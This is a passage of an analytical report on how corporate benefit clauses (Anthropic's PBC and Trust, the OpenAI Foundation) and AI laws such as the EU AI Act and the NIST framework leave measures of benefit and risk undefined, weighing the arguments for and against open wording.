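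But the board sets the objectives, picks the indicators and assesses the results itself. The law doesn't stop it from changing the indicators between statements, and a poor result creates no duty. The statement goes only to stockholders. A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to publish the statement, issue it more often or use a third party's standard, but the law requires none of these.

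Anthropic has had a public benefit purpose since 2021, so its stockholders should have received at least two such statements by now. OpenAI's operating company became a PBC in October 2025 and has until October 2027 to issue its first. Delaware's reporting rule doesn't require either company to publish its statements, so the people the clauses are supposed to benefit may never learn how either board measures benefit.

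To sue over the balancing duty, stockholders in an unlisted company must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Going public therefore made it much easier for Anthropic's stockholders to sue. In April 2026, when index.vn put the company's value on secondary markets at around $1 trillion, 2% was worth about $20 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing share price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which about 22,500 shares would be enough.

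Under this rule, Amazon and Google could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit because they own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, though their shares have no vote on general matters. Someone who lost a job to Anthropic's software could sue only if they also had $2 million in its stock or could find other shareholders to join them. Anyone who sued would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the board's decision.

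### Who judges benefit at Anthropic

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) acknowledges that the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic set up the Trust to supply some of that accountability. The Trust has five positions for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove directors.

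The board has seven seats. The filing for the stock market listing describes the Trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the word "generally" turns out to be important. In Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press (AP) report, the seats divide as follows:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
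| 3 | The other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to an appointment or removal |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, so the Trust can count on three of the seven seats and needs the founders' cooperation for the fourth. The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share owned by a company the seven co-founders set up. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more ordinary shares to the public does not dilute the 50.1%.

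The Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so it can't block the release of a model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might be unable to remove a majority. The Trust probably couldn't sue under the Delaware Code either, because it would be hard to argue that its one share, which has no economic rights and can't be sold, amounts to 2% of the company or is worth $2 million.

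Others may also be able to overrule the Trust. Anthropic's original design let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company defended this by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together, with employees getting their own special class of share. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the agreement that governs the Trust was not public as of early October 2026, so outsiders could not check its rules.

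A stronger Trust would still have no clearer standard to apply, because its legal purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must ensure that the company balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, but they have no instructions on how to weigh these against each other. They also choose their own successors, and the people on whose behalf they act have no say in who the trustees are.

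Anthropic expected the Trust to deal mainly with questions about extreme events, such as whether the company's leaders have incentives to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks. It did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. This division is reasonable if catastrophe is the main danger, but it would leave mostly to the board the gradual effects of AI on wages, prices or free time, which matter a great deal to whether people benefit.

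Anthropic's lawyers could draft precise triggers. Under the company's earlier certificate, the last stage in the Trust's growing power would begin on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. This clause, reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, has an indicator, a threshold and a trigger for when the Trust gets its seats. No similar clause covers the benefit that those seats exist to protect. Even the company's pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund sets only the size of the gift, without specifying what it should achieve.

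Experts AP interviewed concluded that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley, who sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, would ask the right questions about how to measure it. Gadinis is more hopeful about openness, because a listed company has to answer many more questions from investors. He thinks this scrutiny could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's own structure. It will probably bring out more information, though investors mostly ask about what affects the share price.

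### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring was a matter for state attorneys general, who protect the public's interest in charities. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a coalition opposed to the plan reminded them that OpenAI's articles of incorporation dedicate it to benefiting all of humanity and not to "the private gain of any person".

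OpenAI changed the plan, and since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26% of the operating company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation has more formal power than its stake alone would give it, because only it can appoint and remove the company's directors, as Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and a statement that Delaware issued the next day set out what OpenAI promised in return for the states' consent.

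Critics of the restructuring count 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. Delaware's ordinary rule would have them balance the two, so this concession changes their duties.

But it doesn't define the mission. Suppose the directors have to decide whether to release a model that would help doctors diagnose rare diseases but also help criminals break into hospital networks. They can no longer count the revenue in favour of release. They still have to weigh the better diagnoses against the attacks, and "benefits all of humanity" doesn't specify how.

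The attorneys general were more exact about the institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, and within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who don't sit on the company's board. An official can verify the second requirement by counting the directors and checking the date. The attorneys general also act on behalf of people who own no shares. Anthropic, which was never a charity, has no comparable agreement with them.

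Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The arrangement may also change. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has compared the two companies' structures, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms if the current ones make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

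### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, brought a lawsuit that came close to testing its mission in court. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations by turning the organisation into a business that enriches its investors. A federal court in California heard the case in a three-week trial in spring 2026.

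On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge was free to depart from this advisory verdict, but she adopted it. The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

A ruling for either side might not have clarified the benefit clause much. Musk's complaint was about what OpenAI's leaders had promised donors and what they then did with a charity's assets. A court can decide that from emails, contracts and accounts, without deciding whether ChatGPT has made humanity better off. It's hard to see what evidence a court would use to decide that.

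### What the clauses leave out

A judge, trustee or director would have to answer at least eight questions before applying either clause. The table shows how far the companies' current wording and governance settle them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | "All of humanity" | "Humanity" |
| Which goods count, such as income, health or freedom? | Open | Open; "cultural, social and technological" in 2021 |
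| Better off than in what situation? | Open | Open |
| How should the gains be distributed? | Open; "widely and evenly" until the 2024 tax return | Open |
| Over what period? | Open | "Long-term", with no date |
| How do harms offset gains? | Open | Open |
| Who judges? | The company's directors, whom the Foundation appoints | The directors, whom the Trust and the founders choose |
| What follows from failure? | The Foundation may replace directors; stockholders or an attorney general may go to court | The Trust or the other shareholders may replace directors; stockholders may sue |

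The last two rows are the fullest, because corporate law supplies a default answer to both. It has no default for the rest.

Whether a product counts as a benefit can depend on how the open rows are filled in. For example, a company releases a product that affects ten people. Two of them gain 100 each, and the other eight lose 10 each. The total is a gain of 120, or an average of 12 per person, but the median result is a loss of 10, and four in five people are worse off.

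This product would satisfy some of OpenAI's successive wordings but not others. It arguably benefits "humanity as a whole", the phrase in the 2016 tax return, because the total is positive, but it does not spread the benefits "widely and evenly". Whether it benefits "all of humanity" depends on how one reads "all". On a strict reading, everyone must gain, and the product fails that test in eight cases.

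Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This product fails that test but passes the weaker Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If the two winners paid each of the other eight people 10, for a total of 80, they would still have 60 each. The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require them to pay, though, and without payment the eight may not feel that they have benefited.

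So far the example has compared people's situations before and after the release. Two other baselines are just as easy to defend. Without this product, a careless rival might have released a similar one that left the eight people worse off by 25 each and did nothing for the other two. Or the company might have used the same engineers and computers for something more useful, and all ten people would have gained 20 each.

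| Compared with | Each of the two | Each of the eight | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation before the release | +100 | −10 | +120 | −10 |
| A careless rival's product | +100 | +15 | +320 | +15 |
| A more useful project | +80 | −30 | −80 | −30 |

The people and the product are the same in all three rows, and only the comparison changes. Everyone gains compared with the rival, but both the total and the median are negative compared with the more useful project. AI companies often argue that someone less careful would build the technology if they did not, which amounts to choosing the second row. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a rival would have done, and the company making the claim has an interest in concluding that the rival would have done worse.

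Whether people benefit can also depend on the period measured. If the eight people lose 10 in the first year and gain 5 each year after that, they are still behind after two years, break even after three and are ahead after four. A clause about "long-term" benefit would favour waiting, but it doesn't specify how long the eight should have to wait or what to do if the later gains never arrive.

The example makes the clauses look easier to apply than they are, because it measures every effect in the same unit. Real products save some people time, put others out of work and expose others to fraud. To add these effects up, someone has to decide how many hours saved are worth one job lost.

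Under Delaware law, the directors could approve this product or reject it. Either decision would be hard to challenge if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, because a sensible person could make either one. They could choose total gains as the standard in their next statement to stockholders and report a success. The directors must weigh the interests of the eight people who lost 10, but they owe those people no duty, and those people cannot sue.

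### Why a company might avoid a fixed measure

The main defence of such open clauses is that a fixed measure would tie directors to a bad proxy. Suppose that in 2018 OpenAI had defined benefit in its articles as the number of people with free access to its best model, a plausible indicator of how widely it shared the gains. If the directors then learned that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, holding it back would count as a failure. Amending a company's founding documents usually takes a vote of the board and the stockholders, but the directors might have to decide within days whether to release the model.

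Anthropic makes a related argument for the "legal latitude" that the PBC form gives its board. It wants directors to be able to weigh how decisions, such as whether to deploy a particular system, affect outsiders, and it expects the most important cases to be extreme events. Nobody can write a good indicator for an event that has never happened. Gadinis gives a more ordinary example, the sale of Twitter to Musk in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he had offered so much more than their advisers believed the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could have considered such doubts without having set an indicator for them beforehand.

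This is a good argument against putting a number in a certificate of incorporation, but a much weaker one against putting it in the statement that Delaware already requires every two years, because a board that finds its indicator misleading can replace it in the next statement or sooner. The directors could specify whom they count, what baseline they use and what result they would regard as a failure, and then explain any change. They would keep their latitude in an emergency but would find it harder to pick a flattering standard after seeing the results. Without any new law, either company could also adopt a bylaw requiring it to publish the statement and use a standard set by someone else.

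## The case for leaving the wording open

A legislature is in a better position than a company to leave the wording open, because regulators and courts will decide what the law means, whereas a company that writes its own benefit clause usually also judges whether it has kept it. Defenders of open wording in AI law argue that it is better than guessing at numbers, and that governments can agree on a general text years before they could agree on a limit. Legislatures also normally work this way. Schiff cites an analysis of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, which found that more than 99% left meaningful responsibility to government agencies.

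### When a rule is worth its cost

The economic argument comes from Kaplow, who compared what rules and standards cost before and after people act. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance. With a standard, the greater cost usually comes in using it, because each person who wants to obey it and each official or judge who applies it has to work out what it requires.

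In simplified form, let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each of them to one case, and n the number of cases. A "case" here includes a company taking legal advice, not just a lawsuit. The rule is cheaper overall when:

n × (s − r) > R − S

Suppose a precise accuracy rule for hiring software would cost €20 million to research and negotiate, while a clause requiring "appropriate" accuracy would cost €2 million. Checking a system against the rule would cost €2,000, while working out whether its accuracy is appropriate would cost €20,000 in legal advice and expert reports. The rule would save €18,000 per case, so it would take 1,000 cases to recover the extra €18 million spent on writing it.

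Fast-changing technology raises that number because lawmakers have to keep rewriting the rule. An outdated rule may also catch harmless systems or miss harmful ones, and those mistakes have a cost too. The table is based on the assumption that the open clause lasts ten years without revision.

| Situation | Cases needed in ten years to justify a rule |
|---|---|
| One rule lasts the whole ten years | 1,000 |
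| Lawmakers rewrite it every two years, at €20 million each time | About 5,440 |
| They rewrite it as often, and its mistakes cost an extra €9,000 per case | About 10,890 |

If the rule's mistakes cost more than €18,000 per case, no number of cases would justify it.

The EU AI Act's list of banned practices, which works like a rule, has already gone out of date once. The 2024 list did not mention apps that create fake nude images of real people. After such apps spread, legislators had to amend the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the new ban took effect only on 2 December 2026. For systems that can produce such images but aren't intended to, the legislators chose open wording. Providers need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and under the preamble, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art. A fixed list of filters could have gone out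 of date as quickly as the list of bans did.

But AI also increases the number of similar cases. Thousands of firms may build or buy similar software for hiring or lending, and each has to work out what "appropriate" means for nearly the same product. Kaplow's model therefore favours rules for common, settled uses of AI and standards for new or unusual ones, rather than open wording throughout.

The government pays to write a rule, while companies, courts and the people affected pay most of the cost of interpreting a standard. A legislature that considers only its own budget and timetable will therefore choose open wording too often. This could explain why some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, even if nobody wanted a loophole.

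Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can look it up more easily than they can predict how a court will read a standard. In the example, a small company that can't afford €20,000 of advice may guess what the standard requires.

### Agreeing on a text without agreeing on the reasons

The political argument draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. People who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle a practical question if they don't insist on settling the principles first. Two judges can sign the same judgment protecting a worker from dismissal, one because of the worker's rights and the other because the dismissal would be bad for the economy.

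Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Researchers seemed divided between those focused on present harms, such as biased software, and those focused on long-term dangers from much more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their different views. For example, both might support mandatory testing, one to find discrimination and the other to find dangerous capabilities.

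The same reasoning can explain why benefit clauses are so common in international texts. A government that values individual rights and one that values economic growth can both endorse "human-centred" AI. If they had to define the term first, they might not agree on a text, and would then have no shared vocabulary, meetings or reports to build on.

However, Sunstein emphasised agreements in which people settle on a concrete result and leave the theory open. For example, one councillor can vote for a 30 mph speed limit to prevent deaths and another to reduce noise. Benefit clauses resemble the other kind of agreement he distinguished, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as equality, and leave open what it requires in a particular case.

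Sunstein's idea therefore supports numerical limits at least as well as it supports open wording. Governments may be able to agree on a maximum error rate for a medical device without agreeing on what human benefit is. Open wording is easier to defend than a numerical limit when governments can't agree on any concrete result, which happens more often with a worldwide declaration than with a law about one product.

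### How "dangerous" became two degrees

Climate law is the most encouraging precedent for starting with a vague goal. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments committed themselves to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate system, but they did not define "dangerous". European Union ministers backed a limit of 2°C of warming in 1996. Governments adopted that limit under the convention in 2010, eighteen years after setting the goal it was meant to clarify. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they tightened it to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C.

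Governments already had much of what they needed to choose that number. Two UN agencies had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the research. Scientists already measured the average temperature at the Earth's surface, and many climate harms grow as it rises. The convention also required countries to report their emissions, and its members could use their yearly meetings to make the goal more precise.

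An international group of experts published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and in August that year the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. There is still no agreed indicator for AI's effects. No single quantity tracks fairer hiring, safer medical advice and higher wages. The computation used to train a model is easy to count, but harm to people doesn't rise in step with it. A panel can summarise evidence about several harms and benefits, but governments would still have to decide how to weigh them.

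The climate precedent also shows that setting a number for the overall goal achieves little by itself. No government can keep global warming below 2°C alone, but each can limit its own country's emissions. Industrialised countries accepted binding emission targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, more than a decade before the worldwide temperature limit was agreed. This suggests that governments could set limits on particular AI systems without first defining human benefit.

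Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels also rose by more than 40% between 1992 and 2010, while governments waited to set a temperature limit. An earlier limit might not have prevented this, because governments mainly disagreed about who should cut emissions and pay for it. But the precedent is no reason to assume that a vague goal will become precise before much of the harm has happened.

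### Three articles that leave the numbers to the provider

The EU AI Act is the best test of open wording because it combines that wording with fines and a process for adding detail later. Its main requirements concern high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit or law enforcement. Three of its articles involve thresholds but leave nearly all the values to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

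Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, reduce them, and make sure the remaining risk is "acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

For example, two companies might sell software that screens job applications. Before testing, one decides that the software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and the other allows 15%. Each then passes its own test. A regulator could object that 15% doesn't suit the purpose, but Article 9 has no figure for the regulator to cite. The duty to set a threshold before testing still has some value, because it stops a provider from choosing one to fit its results. That constrains providers more than Delaware constrains the boards of public benefit corporations.

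Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. How much oversight is enough depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article's one numerical requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This sets a threshold for the procedure but doesn't limit how often the two people may be wrong.

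Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A buyer can then compare products, but the article sets no minimum.

Defenders of this approach have a good reason for leaving out a general accuracy limit, since the errors that matter most depend on the use. A tool that flags possible tumours for a doctor to check should miss very few, even if it raises many false alarms. A system that helps police identify suspects should miss some matches if that keeps false alarms very rare. One limit for both would be too strict for one kind of error or too lax for the other. Separate limits for each use avoid that problem, and the EU expected technical standards to supply much of the detail.

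### The technical standards that arrived late

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies with a joint committee on AI, draft the technical standards. Companies benefit from using them because, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a system that conforms to an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

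The Commission's original request in 2023 set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In October 2025 they decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier public consultation had a positive result. They would then have to leave comments from that consultation for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that the plan also included a small group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members thought it could undermine consensus.

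At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission pressed the committee to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The committee received a new schedule with strict time limits for dealing with comments, but the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) noted that the dates could still change.

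The first technical standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, more than fourteen months after the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But it mainly supports Article 17, on how a provider organises its quality management, and doesn't supply the values missing from Articles 9, 14 and 15.

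A list from Luxembourg's government, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows where the others stood in July 2026.

| Article | What it requires | Related technical standards in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Acceptable remaining risk, and tests against thresholds set beforehand | Risk management: draft |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Human oversight: draft |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy of computer vision: draft; cybersecurity: draft |
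| 17 | A quality management system | EN 18286: finished |

Any numerical limits in those drafts had no legal effect yet. Their titles suggest that they focus more on methods than limits. The one on computer vision covers "evaluation methods", and the one on bias covers "concepts, measures and requirements". A requirement could include a number, but one that applied across many sectors would have the same problem as a general accuracy limit. If the final versions follow the ISO documents on robustness and bias, which often don't set precise thresholds, providers will have better instructions for choosing a threshold but will still choose it themselves.

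Passing the work to a committee also changes who answers for the result. Voters can remove legislators, but Schiff warns that technical bodies are relatively opaque and that industry sometimes captures them. Setting a maximum rate of wrongful rejections for hiring software requires technical knowledge of what rate is achievable. It also means deciding how many people may unfairly lose a chance at a job, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

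### What the delay changed

The missing standards delayed the law itself. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed late technical standards and other guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. They also said the burden on companies was heavier than expected, a burden Kaplow associated with standards in the legal sense.

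For some systems, the delay could be permanent. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use an exempt system for many years.

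The Omnibus also made some of the Act's wording more open. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support it, and the new text expressly doesn't require them to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Legislators also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale and asked the Commission for a voluntary one, to give companies more flexibility. That may suit small firms, but results will be harder to compare if companies monitor in different ways.

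This is evidence against a common argument for open wording, that legislators can agree on the principle now and experts will soon add the detail. The EU had a legal deadline, an established standards system and a large market waiting for the result, and the detail still came too late. Trying to put numbers in the Act itself might have taken even longer or failed. But the legislators could have set default limits for a few common uses, to apply until a technical standard replaced them. Providers would then have had something to test against while the standard was delayed.

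### A simulated test of the NIST framework

The US NIST framework is more open than the EU AI Act, since each organisation chooses both its measures and how much risk to accept. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested whether people in different jobs could use it at a consumer lender. They used a language model, GPT-5.5, to play four roles:

- an enterprise executive
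- a line executive
- a middle manager
- the owner of the AI system

Each simulated employee dealt with either a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan or a "copilot", a language model that assists the staff who decide on loans. The three problems were a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and staff relying on the system in ways nobody had planned. Simons and Broniatowski generated five answers for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total, and a language model graded them.

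All 120 answers earned full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework's language into suitable tasks, and identifying who was responsible for what. A language model, at least, could therefore use the open wording. The difficulty was getting anyone to act. An answer passed the next test if the work would help the organisation govern the system, for example by getting a warning to someone who could pause it. All 30 answers from the enterprise executive passed, as did 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner.

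The grading partly determined this result. Answers needed a strong connection to someone with authority, and the experimenters had given the executives that authority. Simons and Broniatowski caution against concluding that executives reason better. They see a mismatch between the staff who notice problems first and the managers who can act on them.

Only 22 of the 120 answers included a convincing way to reduce risk. Of those, 17 were about the scoring model and 5 were about the copilot. The scoring model already had thresholds, error checks and records of when staff overrode it, so people knew what to check and correct. With the copilot, the risk came from how staff read its suggestions and wrote up their decisions. Most of the 20 answers about growing reliance on the copilot described the problem well, but none received full marks for reducing risk.

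No real employees took part, and Simons and Broniatowski didn't compare the framework with a version containing numerical limits, so the experiment can't show that thresholds would have helped. The difference between the two systems is consistent with thresholds helping, but the scoring model was also simpler and easier to separate from the work around it.

Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST connect each activity in the framework to a decision, a person who interprets the warning, someone with the authority to act, and the available corrections. NIST could do this and still let each organisation set its own limits, so a defender of open wording could accept the recommendation.

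### Why open principles work better in medicine

Doctors have long worked with open principles. "Do no harm" contains no threshold, yet courts and medical boards still decide whether a doctor has fallen short. In English law, since a 1957 case, a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the treatment as proper. The wording can stay open because other doctors can testify about what competent practice is.

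In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford objected that AI lacks the conditions that make this possible. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, summarise what he found missing:

- clear common aims, and duties to act in someone else's interest
- professional norms
- proven methods of turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability

A doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to recover, but the developer of a hiring system works for a company whose customers are employers, not rejected applicants. If a court asked a group of developers what "appropriate" accuracy was, they might have no shared practice to describe. A doctor who ignores the profession's norms can also lose their licence, whereas most AI developers don't need one.

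The usual argument for open wording is that principles come first and the rest can follow. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) called the emerging agreement on AI principles a "necessary building block" because people can use it to state expectations and evaluate results. The paper also called that agreement fragile, since the documents used different terms and nothing stopped a company or country from switching to another set of principles when that was convenient. Such abstract language gave developers little help in their daily work, and 79% of tech workers in a survey the paper cites wanted practical resources for dealing with ethical questions.

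Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the field's short history, and think researchers have focused too narrowly on properties they can prove mathematically. They suggest checking how developers work as well as what the software does. For the Australian principle that AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment, they would check whether developers captured people's requirements accurately and completely, and whether they made trade-offs in an informed and consultative way. An auditor could look for evidence of both, although meeting these requirements, like other process requirements, wouldn't guarantee a good outcome.

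Some conditions on Mittelstadt's list have started to appear since 2019. The EU AI Act makes providers legally accountable, though its high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect. Portail Qualité's list of finished European standards includes one on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Over time, court decisions and shared methods could give "appropriate" accuracy a reasonably stable meaning, most easily for common products such as credit scoring. They seem less likely to do the same for "benefit to humanity", because developers, customers and the people affected would still want different things from the same system.

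## The case that vague wording protects those it should bind

Critics argue that some drafters prefer to leave out detail, while defenders of open wording assume that drafters would add it if they could. According to the critics, a company that would lose money under a numerical threshold prefers wording that nobody can prove it has breached. They add that such companies have seats on the committees that settle the wording, or lobby the legislatures that do. If the critics are right, vague wording should survive even after researchers find a good indicator.

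None of this requires bad faith. An engineer on a standards committee may sincerely think a limit is premature, and may reach that view more easily because their employer would have to meet it. Proving that anyone used a committee seat to keep a numerical limit out of a text takes evidence of how the text changed and why, beyond the fact that they had a seat and a motive.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for companies that talk about ethics to avoid regulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) described policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology and treated ethics as the easy option. On one conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She held the British government responsible for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6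 million people without a legal basis. Data protection law at least defines a breach, but a company can call itself ethical whatever happened to the data.

Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- outsiders take part early and regularly
- someone independent oversees the work
- the company is open about how it reaches decisions
- it keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice
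- the commitment doesn't replace fundamental rights
- the company states what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law

None of these is a number, but even a numerical threshold would not help much if the company that set it could also change it and judge whether it had been met.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against dismissing moral philosophy altogether because companies misuse the word "ethics". Someone still has to reason about which risks are acceptable before anyone can write a limit. The charge of ethics washing also describes a general pattern, so it can't establish why any particular text is vague.

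### The red lines in the EU guidelines

The best-known case is the ethics guidelines that 52 experts wrote for the European Commission, which published them in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and covert AI systems, all of which could be banned without a new indicator.

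Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that industry representatives pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions" for readers to weigh. Industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats, with 23 experts employed by companies and three from lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics.

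Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl in particular. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a lobbying organisation whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) quotes her as calling the group's work balanced. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

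This account comes from two people who lost the argument, but they were present for it, and they describe a specific deletion and who wanted it. Industry was not behind every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, was also cut. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in.

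The EU AI Act bans social scoring, one of the practices on Metzinger's list, so a limit missing from the voluntary guidelines became binding law five years later. The delay may still have helped companies. The experts had suspended their discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, and Metzinger complained that companies prolong ethical debate to postpone laws.

### Who drafts the technical standards

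The joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the technical standards for the EU AI Act doesn't publish a list of its members. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who claimed to take part.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
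| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, so its employees can speak for several countries at once. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft, and the closer the finished standard stays to that draft, the less the companies have to change.

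The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". He also said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The Commission replied that an industry majority is a "functional feature" of highly technical work, and that more civil society experts take part than in standard-setting for other safety laws. Commission officials also follow the discussions to keep the standards in line with the Act (European Commission, 2025).

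The Commission has a point, because companies know best what error rates their systems can achieve. The evidence shows that industry holds seats on the committee, and the chair's remark suggests how many participants want to use them. But nobody has published a draft from which company representatives removed a numerical limit. Such a draft may not exist, or the committee's confidentiality rules may have kept it private.

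### What changed in New York's AI law

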